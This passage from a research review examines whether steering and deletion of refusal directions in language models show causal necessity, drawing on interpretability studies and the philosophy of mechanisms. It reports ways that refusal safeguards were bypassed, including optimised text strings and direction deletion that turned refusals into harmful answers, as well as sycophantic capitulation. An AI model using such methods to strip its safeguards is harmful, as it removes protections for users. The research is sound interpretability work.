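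The result from Wollschläger and colleagues is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. Their search trained every direction towards the same target answers, which they had produced with the difference-of-means direction, and they measured independence only at the last token of the prompt. Cheng and colleagues had found that refusal vectors made in different ways act through largely the same connections. To test whether the model ever uses the extra directions, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for and found strings of text that lowered the model's activation along one of them. With these strings, 36 per cent of the requests got past the model's safeguards, about as many as when the researchers deleted that direction. Ordinary text can therefore change the activation, but the search also rewarded compliance directly, so the strings may have worked partly by another route.

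Deleting the new directions also had smaller side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, deleting the difference-of-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while deleting a gradient-based direction lowered it only to 56.7. Some of the side effect that Arditi and colleagues reported therefore came from their choice of direction rather than the loss of refusal.

### Whether "necessary" survives

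The original deletion result still holds even though other directions exist, because a behaviour can depend on each of several directions, as it does for the second prompt in the table. However, the result does not show that the deleted direction held all the information the model uses to refuse.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this objection to deleting single directions in general. Such a deletion shows whether a model is fragile to the loss of one coordinate, but a test of necessity should show whether the model can still do the task once the information is gone. Researchers can check that the information is gone by training a new classifier on the edited activations. In one model that judged whether a count was odd or even, deleting the direction a classifier had used reduced accuracy by 0.02 per cent, while erasing all the directions that carried the information removed nearly all of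 the model's ability to do the task.

Refusal can behave in a similar way. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) deleted more and more of the main directions along which safety training appears to shift activations. A Llama model refused 97 of 100 requests before the edit. The table shows how many it refused after deletion in a narrow band of layers.

| Directions deleted | Main directions | Random directions |
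|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 97 |
| 3 | 80 | 94 |
| 5 | 92 | 93 |
| 10 | 66 | 96 |
| 20 | 10 | 87 |
| 50 | 3 | 95 |

Deleting one direction was enough in a Gemma model, but a Qwen model needed more. The study describes redundancy as a plausible explanation but does not rule out others. For example, the directions with the largest shifts in activations may not matter most for refusal, so many may have to be deleted before the important ones are reached. Deleting more directions did not always have more effect, as refusals rose from 80 to 92 when five were deleted instead of three.

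### Refusing for different reasons

A model may decline a request because it is harmful, because the model lacks the ability to fulfil it, or because the model doesn't understand the question. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. They used three models of roughly seven to nine billion parameters.

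The directions for different categories differed a good deal. In Gemma 2 9B, their cosine similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were close, at 0.92, while those for incomplete questions and wrongly refused harmless requests were almost at right angles, at −0.06. Directions computed from different prompts in the same category had similarities of about 0.95 or more, so sampling error does not explain the differences between categories.

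Adding almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything. The test set contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and the unedited model refused half of them. With a direction added, Gemma refused at least 92 per cent of each kind. The main exception was the direction for incomplete questions in Qwen 7B, which left the refusal rate at about half.

The kind of refusal depended on which direction the researchers added. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma cited its own limitations in declining each of 25 harmful requests. With the direction for incomplete questions, it usually treated the request as unclear. Counting refusals alone would have made the 11 directions look interchangeable. The pattern was less clear in the other two models, which often gave safety reasons regardless of the direction.

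Deletion gave very different results. In Gemma, deleting any one of the 11 directions stopped at most 14 per cent of refusals on a mixed set of 227 prompts, and most deletions stopped almost none. Joad and colleagues also deleted directions computed from all the categories together. This stopped 46 per cent of refusals on average, which they take as evidence of a shared core.

Their detailed results complicate this explanation. A direction computed from a single dataset of safety prompts stopped 76 per cent of Gemma's refusals, although the category direction from the same dataset had stopped only 2 per cent. Mixing categories was therefore not essential. In Qwen 7B, the effect of the mixed direction ranged from 17 to 64 per cent depending on which prompts the researchers sampled. With so much variation, a failed deletion shows little about whether the model uses the category's features.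 In Llama 3 8B, the two tests used different vectors, because the researchers took the added and deleted directions from different layers and tokens.

Deleting one safety direction and measuring each category separately gives better evidence for a shared component. On prompts that Gemma had always refused, refusals fell to between 0 and 15 per cent in the safety categories. They fell to between 34 and 45 per cent for requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as if it were a person. The direction thus contributed to many refusals unrelated to harm, but a substantial share of these persisted without it.

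*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* examines refusals caused by an instruction to refuse everything. It calls a behaviour t-dimensional if control improves as researchers add or delete more directions together, up to t, and then levels off. An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent. The study tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B.

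In both Llama and Qwen, one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and different ways of computing it worked about equally well. Even five directions failed to control refusals that the models were instructed to give. Deleting all five had little effect in Llama, while in Qwen it changed some refusals but damaged the text. The directions that controlled safety refusals also had little effect once the instructions told the model to refuse every request.

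Instructed refusal may still have a simple representation. The study computed the safety directions from prompts alone, but the others from prompts with a finished refusal or answer attached. The second set may therefore describe a refusal the model has already written rather than what makes it start one. The comparison still limits Arditi's claim, because a direction can be necessary for refusing harmful requests without being necessary for refusal in general.

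### Why a direction can steer and still fail deletion

Sometimes a direction can be used to detect and steer a behaviour, but deleting the direction has no effect on the behaviour. The model may have other, redundant ways of producing the behaviour, or it may never use the direction. The direction may also mix the feature that drives the behaviour with something else that happened to differ between the two sets of prompts used to find the direction.

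Suppose a researcher studying sycophancy compares prompts where a model agrees with a user's mistake to prompts where it corrects the mistake, and the first set happens to be more informal. The first entry of each activation measures informality, and the second measures the feature that drives agreement. The model agrees whenever the second entry is above 2. If the first set's mean is higher by 4 in informality and by 3 in the agreement feature, the normalised difference of means is r = (0.8, 0.6).

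| Test prompt | Activation | Reading along r | After adding 5r | After deleting r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone, model corrects | (0, 1) | 0.6 | (4, 4), agrees | (−0.48, 0.64), corrects |
| Neutral tone, model agrees | (0, 4) | 2.4 | (4, 7), agrees | (−1.92, 2.56), agrees |
| Very formal, model agrees | (−6, 4) | −2.4 | (−2, 7), agrees | (−4.08, 5.44), agrees |

On the neutral prompts, the reading along the direction separates agreement from correction, and adding the direction turns a correction into agreement, but deleting it does not stop the agreement. On the formal prompt, deleting the direction strengthens the feature that the deletion was supposed to remove.

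A mixed direction weakens deletion much more than addition. If r has a cosine similarity of c with the direction that matters, adding αr supplies αc of the relevant feature, and the researcher can make up for a low c by raising α. Deleting r from an activation that consists purely of that feature removes only a share c² of it, which is 36 per cent when c is 0.6 and 9 per cent when c is 0.3.

A researcher can check for this problem by looking at what varies most among prompts in the same set. In the example, informality would vary widely among prompts that all lead to agreement. Removing that variation before computing the difference of means gives (0, 1), and deleting this direction does stop the agreement. A low similarity between the original and corrected directions suggests that the original contains much besides what drives the behaviour. Before relying on either direction, the researcher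 should delete it on new prompts and confirm that the behaviour changes as expected, by more than chance would explain.

Because the correction removes the largest variation within a set, it can also discard part of the relevant feature if that feature varies widely there. It does not help when later layers rebuild the deleted component, or when the model does not represent the feature as a direction at all.

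*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses deletion to study, in eight models, a form of sycophancy in which a model gives up a correct answer. The deletion also affects the model's first answer, so the study compares only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the edit. As a control, it deletes a direction that had failed an earlier validation test. If deleting that direction also changed the behaviour, the edit would be disturbing the model in some general way. A rejected direction is probably a stricter control than a random one, because it comes from the same kind of data and is likely to account for more of each activation.

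### The same shift, different answers

Deletion can also appear to succeed or fail depending on what the researcher measures. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) studied models that accept speech through an audio component joined to an existing language model. They wanted to know which of the two carries the refusal of a harmful spoken request. They turned 588 harmful prompts and matched harmless ones into speech, computed directions from some categories of harm, and tested them on others.

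Their main measure was the refusal margin at the first token of the answer:

G = log(total probability of openers such as "Sorry") − log(total probability of openers such as "Sure")

Qwen2.5-Omni's margin on harmful requests averaged 6.85, and a margin of that size means that refusal openers are about 940 times as probable as compliant ones. Deleting the direction at layer 16 of the language model lowered the margin by 7.10, while deleting the corresponding direction where the audio component joins the language model lowered it by only 0.013. Random directions had almost no effect.

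At layer 8, the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, yet deleting it there changed the margin by only −0.10. Deleting the directions at layers 8 to 15 together changed it by −6.01. Self-repair after single deletions could account for this difference, but deleting the direction at layer 15 alone also has a large effect.

Foo and Lee also tried a rescue, in which they recorded each prompt's reading along the layer 16 direction, deleted the direction and then added the recorded amount back. This restored 95 per cent of the margin, but a high recovery was to be expected because adding the reading back largely undoes the deletion at the token where they recorded it.

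Part of the original effect may come from the form of the prompts, because the harmless ones followed fixed templates and the harmful ones did not. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless prompts, the change at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. They therefore describe the direction as linked to refusal and do not claim that it represents harmfulness.

The results were more surprising when the models wrote complete answers. The table covers the four models tested on new categories, and its last column shows the share of refusals that became harmful answers after the deletion.

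| Model | Average margin, no edit | Change after deletion | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

From the margin alone, a researcher would conclude that refusal depends on the direction to a similar extent in all four models, but the direction would seem essential in Qwen2.5-Omni and irrelevant in DeSTA2.5 if only harmful answers were reported.

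The models' different starting margins explain some of the gap. Subtracting the change from Ultravox's original margin leaves 5.43, at which refusal openers would still be about 230 times as probable as compliant ones. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from separate runs. Starting margins also cannot explain the whole gap, because the same calculation gives Voxtral a lower final margin than Qwen2.5-Omni, although fewer of Voxtral's refusals became harmful answers. The first token may not predict the rest of the answer well. Dang and Ngo found Gemma answers that opened without a refusal and then deflected the request. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin agreed with the judgement of the full text for 97 per cent of answers with a margin far from zero, but for only 70 per cent of answers written after the deletion.

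### Asking a question instead of answering

The two tests have also produced fairly consistent results for a behaviour other than refusal. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave models requests with a mildly objectionable premise, such as drafting a message with an unkind slant. For 42 of 100 such requests, Llama 3.3 70B asked a clarifying question instead of answering, which the study calls a derail. A panel of AI models classified the responses.

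Jalal-Kamali computed a difference of means at layer 40 from half of the requests, then added it to the activations in varying amounts on the other half. Negative amounts push the activations in the opposite direction.

| Amount added | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derails (%) | 0 | 4 | 16 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 86 |

Addition raised the rate of the behaviour from 40 per cent with no edit to 86 per cent at the greatest strength. Jalal-Kamali's summary gives a rise from 0 to 86 per cent because it compares the two ends of the scale. Activations at that layer have a typical length of 12.1, so the strongest edit was about as long as the activation itself. If addition never prevented a derail, Pearl's probability of sufficiency is (0.86 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.77 at a strength of 12, but only 0.17 at a strength of 3. The steady rise is more informative than the maximum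 because it suggests that the direction is instructive and not merely permissive. The text stayed fluent at both extremes.

For the deletion test, Jalal-Kamali removed the direction at all 80 layers, then swapped the two halves of the requests and repeated the experiment.

| Requests tested | Derails, no edit | Direction deleted | Random direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
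| Second half | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

When the same requests were run before and after the deletion, 14 of the original derails in the first half (67 per cent) stopped and 2 new ones appeared. In the second half, 18 (78 per cent) stopped and no new ones appeared. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result does not depend on one lucky selection of prompts.

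The random direction is a weak control here too, because it typically accounts for only about 1 per cent of the activation's length. Deleting it changed the wording of most answers but hardly changed how often the model derailed. Jalal-Kamali reports this comparison only for deletion, so the effect of adding a random vector as long as the whole activation remains unclear.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. A classifier trained on Llama 3.3 70B's activations predicted derails with 87 per cent balanced accuracy. The same method reached 72 per cent with the activations of a much smaller Llama model that had not written any of the responses. The smaller model's activations can only have carried information about the requests, such as how ambiguous they were. The direction may therefore partly measure ambiguity, which would give the larger model an ordinary reason to ask for clarification.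 Deleting the direction would then stop derails because the model no longer represents the request as ambiguous, even if its ability to ask questions is intact.

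## What makes a part belong to a mechanism

The direction that controls Llama's clarifying questions passed both tests, but it may represent whether a request is ambiguous rather than the model's decision to ask about it. Philosophers of science have studied the same problem, mostly with examples from biology. They ask what an experiment must show to establish that a part belongs to a behaviour's mechanism and is not just a place where someone can disturb the behaviour.

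### Changing one thing and nothing else

Much of this work builds on the philosopher James Woodward's interventionism, which holds that X causes Y if some ideal intervention on X would change Y. An ideal intervention changes X in such a way that any change in Y is due only to the change in X. A barometer shows why this condition matters. Its reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. Moving the dial at random has no effect on the weather. But if an experimenter sets the dial to match the measured air pressure, storms will still follow low readings, and the dial will wrongly appear to cause them.

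The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, which Woodward wrote, lists four conditions that an ideal intervention I on X has to meet:

1. I alone fixes the value of X and overrides its usual causes.
2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial breaks this condition if patients recover because they took a pill, whatever was in it.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The experimenter who checks the air pressure breaks this one.
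4. I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

Whether a steering edit meets these conditions depends on what X is. X could be the reading along a direction r, which is a number, or the concept that r is supposed to represent, such as the model's judgement that a request is harmful. Let Y be whether the model refuses.

Directional ablation meets the first condition for the reading, because it sets the reading to zero for every prompt. Addition does not, because the new reading still depends on the old one. This dependence matters little if the researcher runs each prompt with and without the edit, because the edit alone causes the difference between the two readings.

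Running the same prompt twice also meets the third condition, because a difference between the runs can't come from the prompt. But ablation removes more from a typical refused prompt than from a typical answered one, so comparing its effects on the two kinds of prompt also means comparing ablations of different sizes.

The second and fourth conditions are harder to assess, because whether the edits meet them depends on what X is. If X is only the reading, both edits meet them, because they change nothing else in the activation at that point and every later change follows from the new reading. If X is a concept, both edits can fail to meet them. The direction may also encode the length or tone of the prompts used to compute it, and these may affect refusal independently of the concept. Directions also overlap, so an edit along r can shift other features that influence refusal.

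Normalisation spreads the change further. In the earlier three-number example, the new prompt's activation of (2, 1, 4) has length 4.58, so its last entry becomes 0.87 when the next layer divides the vector by its length. Ablation reduces the length to 4.12, so the same entry becomes 0.97. Adding 5r increases the length to 8.12, so the entry becomes 0.49. Neither edit changes the last entry directly, but the next layer receives a stronger version of it after ablation and a much weaker one after addition.

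Both edits are therefore close to ideal interventions on a number. Papers about refusal or sycophancy usually draw conclusions about the concept, and it is much less certain that the edits are close to ideal interventions on that.

When an intervention on X is used to test whether X affects Y, Woodward calls it fat-handed if it also changes causes of Y that do not lie on the route through X. Pounding an almond into paste changes its colour, but it is a poor way to find out what the colour does because it changes so much else. Removing a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex by suction was fat-handed because it also cut fibres that connect other regions. Adding a self-awareness vector that overlaps with the refusal direction is fat-handed too, if the aim is to learn what self-awareness does.

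The zebra finch experiments went wrong in a different way. As far as Otchy and colleagues could tell, the drug stayed within Nif, and silencing Nif did disrupt the song. By Woodward's standard, Nif was a cause of normal singing on the day it was silenced, even though the birds could sing two days after losing it. So even an ideal intervention may not show what kind of contribution a cause makes.

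### Better and worse causes

Woodward's later work offers three ways to grade causal claims that have already passed the basic test.

Stability is the extent to which a causal relation still holds when background conditions change. When Arditi and colleagues deleted the refusal direction in the largest Qwen model, the deletion worked about equally well with and without the default instructions. In the largest Llama 2 model, it rarely worked unless the researchers left the instructions out. Refusal depends on the direction in both models, but the dependence is far less stable in Llama 2.

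A cause can be specific in two senses. It can work like a dial, with many settings that each produce a different effect, or it can affect one thing and little else. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) explores Woodward's suggestion that specificity can help separate instructive causes from permissive ones. In the earlier car example, the accelerator is specific in the first sense and petrol is not. A steering vector can be specific in the first sense but not the second, for example if it raises the rate of a behaviour smoothly as the dose increases but also changes how the model handles harmful requests.

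Proportionality concerns how much detail belongs in the description of a cause. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, saying that it pecked because the target was scarlet is misleading, since it would also have pecked at a crimson one. The claim "this vector causes refusal" may be too specific in the same way. Wollschläger and colleagues found regions of directions that control refusal, and Cheng and colleagues found that rather different vectors act through largely the same connections. The region or the shared pathway may be the more proportionate cause.

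A description can also be too broad. On an interventionist account, "raising the reading causes refusal" implies that every increase in the range under discussion would cause refusal. That is false if small increases do nothing and very large ones produce gibberish, so the claim needs to specify the sizes of increase that cause refusal.

### Mutual manipulability

A cause of a behaviour need not be part of the mechanism for it. When someone taps a roundworm on the head, the worm backs away. The tap causes the retreat but is not part of the worm's mechanism for retreating, while certain touch-sensitive neurons are. Many other parts of the worm play no role in the retreat. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for which parts belong to a mechanism, called mutual manipulability. On his account, a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing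 the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part.

Craver based the account on three kinds of experiment that neuroscientists already perform. Each has a counterpart in steering research. (The name "activation experiment" has nothing to do with the activations of a language model.)

| Experiment | In the worm | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Silence the neuron, tap the head and see whether the worm retreats | Delete the direction, give a harmful request and see whether the model refuses |
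| Stimulation | Make the neuron fire without a tap and see whether the worm retreats | Add the direction on a harmless request and see whether the model refuses |
| Activation | Tap the head and record the neuron while the worm retreats | Give a harmful request and record the reading while the model refuses |

Interference and stimulation experiments change the part and measure the behaviour, whereas activation experiments start from the behaviour and measure the part. A study therefore does all three if it computes a direction from harmful and harmless prompts (activation), adds it (stimulation) and deletes it (interference).

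Requiring results in both directions excludes some things that accompany a mechanism's activity without being part of it. For example, blood flow to a brain region rises while a person performs a mental task, so it passes the activation test. But Craver points out that preventing the rise would not stop the person performing the task, so the change in blood flow is not part of the mechanism.

Craver also mentions a fourth kind of experiment, in which researchers suppress the behaviour as a whole and see how the parts change, but sets it aside because neuroscientists rarely do it. This experiment is easier with language models. When Arditi and colleagues added a meaningless string to harmful requests, the model stopped refusing and its activation along the refusal direction fell.

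### Can anyone manipulate a whole without its parts?

Craver spelled out "changing" in terms of Woodward's ideal interventions. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that this cannot work. Suppose an experimenter intervenes on a worm's retreat and a neuron's firing changes. They consider three explanations:

- The retreat caused the neuron to fire. But the firing is part of the retreat, and a whole does not cause its own parts, just as speaking a sentence does not cause someone to speak its first half.
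- The intervention changed the firing, which then caused the retreat. This again makes a part and its whole into cause and effect.
- The intervention changed both the retreat and the firing directly. In that case it was not an ideal intervention.

If there are no ideal interventions on a whole with respect to its parts, nothing satisfies Craver's account. Otherwise, belonging to a mechanism is a form of causation, which Craver denies.

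One response is to accept that such interventions are fat-handed and treat this as the criterion for being a part. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (Romero, 2015) uses this criterion to explain how a mechanism relates to its parts without any causation between them. Baumgartner and Casini developed a related idea, the No De-Coupling theory, which holds that the members of a set of parts constitute a behaviour if every cause of the behaviour also changes at least one of them, however many further causes researchers discover. The set must also contain no redundant members.

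The theory suggests a demanding test for steering. A researcher would collect as many ways of changing refusal as possible, such as jailbreaks, new instructions and other steering vectors, and check whether each also changes something in the proposed set of features. The biology features that Cui and colleagues held fixed seem to fail this test, because the restoring vectors brought back correct answers without measurably changing those features. They cannot be the complete set, though some might belong to it.

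Another response is to relax the definition of an intervention. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, does this for cases in which one variable depends on another without being its effect. An intervention on a whole may then also change the parts on which the whole depends. Krickel (2018), in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, adopts a version of this idea but notes that on its own it again makes belonging to a mechanism a causal relation. To solve this, Krickel divides the behaviour into temporal stages. A part can cause a stage, or be an effect of one, without causing the behaviour as a whole. For example, a reading at a middle layer could be an effect of the model processing a request and a cause of the apology that follows.

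### Matching the two directions of experiment

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, also divide the behaviour in time, describing it as a process that runs from an input, such as the tap, to an output, such as the backward movement. A part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the two. "Intervening on the whole" then means only supplying the input, so nobody has to manipulate a whole separately from its parts, which answers the charge of incoherence. The account also fits steering research well, because researchers make a model refuse by giving it a prompt.

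The revised account, "matched interlevel experiments", keeps the three kinds of experiment and adds a condition. The activity that the experimenter produces or prevents must be the same kind that the input normally produces, and the two must have overlapping ranges of values.

Craver and colleagues give two examples of a mismatch. In the first, a tap might make a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, while an experimenter stimulates it at a steady 80 pulses a second. These are different activities, even though both can be called "activation". In the second, brushing the worm's head makes a neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can make the same neuron fire so much that it dies. Both findings are about firing rate, but no amount of brushing will kill the neuron.

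The matching condition rules out Z in the earlier circuit, 2A + 0.1Z > 1, where Z affects the behaviour only when an experimenter forces it to extreme values. If the input that switches on A also raises Z from 0 to 1, Z passes all three experiments although the circuit never relies on it. Z fails only the matching condition, because the input never takes it outside that range.

In a steering study, matching would require the researcher to:

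1. Record the reading on unedited prompts, at every layer and token where an edit will take place.
2. Add only enough to bring a harmless prompt into the range seen on refused prompts. If refused prompts read between 5 and 9, a prompt with a reading of 2 needs an addition of between 3 and 7.
3. Lower the reading on harmful prompts to a value that occurs on answered prompts, which may not be zero.
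4. Reproduce the natural pattern across tokens. If the reading normally rises only at the end of a request, adding a constant at every token resembles the steady train of pulses.
5. Check that the output is the same behaviour. In Joad and colleagues' experiments, some added directions made Gemma treat a harmful request as unclear, which differs from refusing it as harmful.

Arditi and colleagues' addition roughly meets the second requirement at the layer where they computed the direction, but it probably fails the fourth.

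### Why matched values may not be enough

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, construct a system that satisfies every condition of the new account, even though the input never affects the output through the part in question. The system has a second route that always follows the input, and its behaviour depends on the context.

| Context | When the part is on | What the output requires | Experiment that succeeds |
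|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | The part and the second route | Interference |
| 2 | Only if someone forces it on | The part alone | Stimulation |
| 3 | When the input is on | The second route alone | Activation |

In contexts 1 and 2 the input does not influence the part, and in context 3 the part does not influence the output. An experimenter who ran each experiment in a different context would wrongly conclude that the part carries the input's effect. The values match too, since the part is either on or off in every context.

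Steering studies are open to this error when they compute a direction from one collection of prompts, delete it on a second and add it on a third. The collections may differ in topic, format or system prompt as well as harmfulness. Using pairs of prompts that differ only in harmfulness would reduce the risk. Baumgartner and Casini recommend a more direct test. The researcher keeps the context fixed, holds the second route at the value it would have had if the input had not changed, and then changes the input. If the output still changes, the influence must have passed through some other route, such as the part.

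Craver and colleagues present their conditions as sufficient but not necessary for belonging to a mechanism, and they describe two kinds of part that the conditions miss. Either of a person's kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood alone, so removing one has little effect. A bicycle will not work without its bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals, but the bracket does not change when someone pedals, and stimulating it cannot make the bicycle move.

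Redundant refusal directions would be like the kidneys, and a feature that is equally strong on every prompt would be like the bracket. Subtracting one mean from another would cancel the feature out, but deleting it might stop the model from doing anything, including refusing.

Baumgartner and Casini object that an account which never rules anything out cannot distinguish good explanations from bad ones. They also ask why the bracket should count as a part when gravity, which cycling equally requires, does not. Under their own theory, both kidneys are parts and the bracket is not. The objection is a good one against a definition of a mechanism. It matters less to a researcher judging whether the evidence for a particular direction is good enough, because a sufficient test is useful for that even if it misses some parts.

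### Precise tools and unknown errors

More precise interventions will not necessarily settle such questions. In *Optogenetics, Pluralism and Progress*, Sullivan (2016) argues this about optogenetics, which some neuroscientists have credited with proving both necessity and sufficiency. Researchers can use a tool to find causal links only to the extent that they know what errors it makes, and they may not discover those errors by using that tool alone.

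Sullivan's example is Otchy and colleagues' work on rats. If the researchers had used only light or a drug, they would probably have concluded that the motor cortex carries out the lever-pressing skill. They discovered the problem by comparing these methods with lesioning, a method whose errors neuroscientists understand better. The same laboratory had found that rats could not learn the skill if they lost this part of the cortex before training. Sullivan also credits the group with looking beyond the region they had silenced to the circuits connected to it. Other critics whom Sullivan cites would go further and break the behaviour into components.

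Sullivan's argument also applies to steering edits, even though they are far more precise than a flash of light. Dang and Ngo's centred ablation made Llama 3.2 3B comply with far more harmful requests than ordinary ablation did. Both edits did exactly what their formulas specify, and only comparing them showed that ordinary ablation had underestimated how much refusal depends on the feature.

### Testing an explanation of the whole computation

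Causal abstraction is the interpretability method closest to these philosophical accounts. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of how the network might produce a behaviour and proposes which features of the network correspond to the model's variables. The researcher then copies a feature's value from the network's run on one prompt into its run on another and checks whether the answer changes as the simple model predicts.

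Suppose that, in the simple model, a network refuses a request if it is harmful or unclear. Copying the "harmful" value from a harmless request into a clear, harmful one should then stop the refusal, but copying it into an unclear, harmful one should not, because the request is still unclear. In an ordinary ablation study, a refusal that persists is evidence against the direction. Here it supports the hypothesis, which predicts it. The score is the share of exchanges in which the network gives the predicted answer.

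A high score is still not conclusive. Lin and Liu point out that researchers often use an optimiser to search for matching features, and the optimiser may find a correspondence that the network does not use.

Joshi and colleagues also recommend causal abstraction as evidence that a steering vector is a variable in the model's own computation. They want the vector to keep working on new kinds of prompt, to act within a limited part of activation space, and to combine with the model's other computations as the hypothesis predicts.

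More generally, they ask authors to say where a claim stands on Pearl's hierarchy. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals about individual cases, the same three kinds of claim that they separated for refusal. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. They place necessity on the top rung because it concerns individual prompts, as Pearl's PN does. Even with paired runs, researchers have to specify what they hold fixed.

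Evidence from the right rung does not guarantee a unique answer, however. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, several explanations of a model may fit every experiment so far, and the researcher can then claim only what those explanations have in common. Some interpretability researchers reply that methods should be judged by whether they work on useful tasks. Joshi and colleagues respond that success on one set of prompts often fails to carry over to another, and that knowing a method's assumptions helps predict when it will fail to do so.

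Lin and Liu similarly want researchers, when reporting results, to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification". A large ablation effect validates the claim that the edit matters, but it does not show that the edit removed the whole concept or that the concept is where the researcher looked.

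After examining the first ten papers, the researchers had two people code 30 papers and again found no section devoted to such assumptions. This result adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section. The coders also judged that between 19 and 26 of the papers offered a measure of success in place of an argument for the causal claim, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements.

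The proposal does not depend on these counts. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill the new sections with boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that an experiment could disprove. A study of refusal might state, for instance, that its direction carries nothing else that affects refusal, that its edits stay within the natural range, and that no other route takes over after deletion. Each of these assumptions has failed in at least one steering or ablation experiment on language models.

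## Exchanging and restoring values the model produces itself

In the matched experiments that Craver and colleagues describe, researchers set a part only to values it takes in normal operation. Ordinary steering may produce other values, because the researcher chooses how much of a direction to add and usually keeps the amount that works best. Che and Li avoid that choice by taking values from other runs of the same model. If a feature has the value 12 when the model declines a question, they set it to 12 while the model processes a similar question it would normally answer, and check whether it now declines.

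### Installation, removal and rescue

The tests pair a target prompt, c₁, which tends to produce the behaviour, with a comparison prompt, c₀, which is of the same type but tends not to. In the main task, the behaviour is declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Both prompts ask for a fact, such as who directed a film, but the target prompt asks about an entity the model has no information about.

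Let Z₁ and Z₀ be the feature's unedited values on the target and the comparison. Let Y(c, z) be the share of prompts of type c that the model declines when the feature has the value z. The natural contrast is the ordinary difference between the two types:

Δ = Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)

Installation gives the comparison prompt the target's value, and removal gives the target prompt the comparison's value. Che and Li express both effects as fractions of the natural contrast:

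installation = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

Rescue takes three runs of the target prompt:

1. Run it without an edit and record the feature's value.
2. Run it with an edit at an earlier layer that changes the feature and makes the model decline less often.
3. Keep the earlier edit, write the recorded value back in at the feature's own layer, and see how much of the behaviour returns.

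rescue = (Y after restoring − Y after the earlier edit) / (Y without an edit − Y after the earlier edit)

The counts below come from Llama 3.1 8B. The feature is a difference of means between unknown and known entities, and the edits act on the last token of the entity's name at layer 15.

| Run | Questions declined, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Known entity, no edit | 120 |
| Known entity, value from an unknown entity | 280 |
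| Unknown entity, no edit | 299 |
| Unknown entity, value from a known entity | 287 |
| Unknown entity, earlier edit | 249 |
| Unknown entity, earlier edit and restored value | 262 |

The natural contrast is 299 − 120 = 179 questions. Installation is (280 − 120)/179 = 0.89, removal is (299 − 287)/179 = 0.07, and rescue is (262 − 249)/(299 − 249) = 0.26.

Che and Li measure a feature's sufficiency by installation, and the model's use of it by the larger of removal and rescue. They take the larger because either test can miss a feature that the model relies on. Removal misses a redundant part of an OR circuit, but rescue can detect it because restoring that part alone brings the behaviour back. In an AND circuit, removal can detect a part that rescue misses, because restoring one part alone is not enough.

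Dividing by the natural contrast also shows how large the effect is relative to that contrast, which a raw success rate does not show. For example, a rise of 10 percentage points is half of a 20-point contrast but an eighth of an 80-point one.

### A feature that steers strongly and carries little

The audit focuses on a pair of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B that Javier Ferrando and colleagues reported in 2025. One tends to be more active on entities the model knows, and the other on entities it does not. Ferrando's group had found that adding the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every question about unknown entities.

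Che and Li first confirmed that this steering works. On 400 questions about unknown players, films, cities and songs, they added a vector about twice as long as the activations at every token from the entity's name to the end of the prompt. The share of questions the model declined rose from 33 to 79 per cent. Scoring with a rule that searches for stock phrases, like the one in the original study, gave 92 per cent instead of 79, so the size of the effect depends partly on the scoring.

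They then used 400 new questions and set the feature to fixed values at only the last token of the name. Without an edit, the feature's value at that token had a median of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7.

| Feature's reading | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| No edit | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of the natural range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the level that the published steering reaches | 49.0% |

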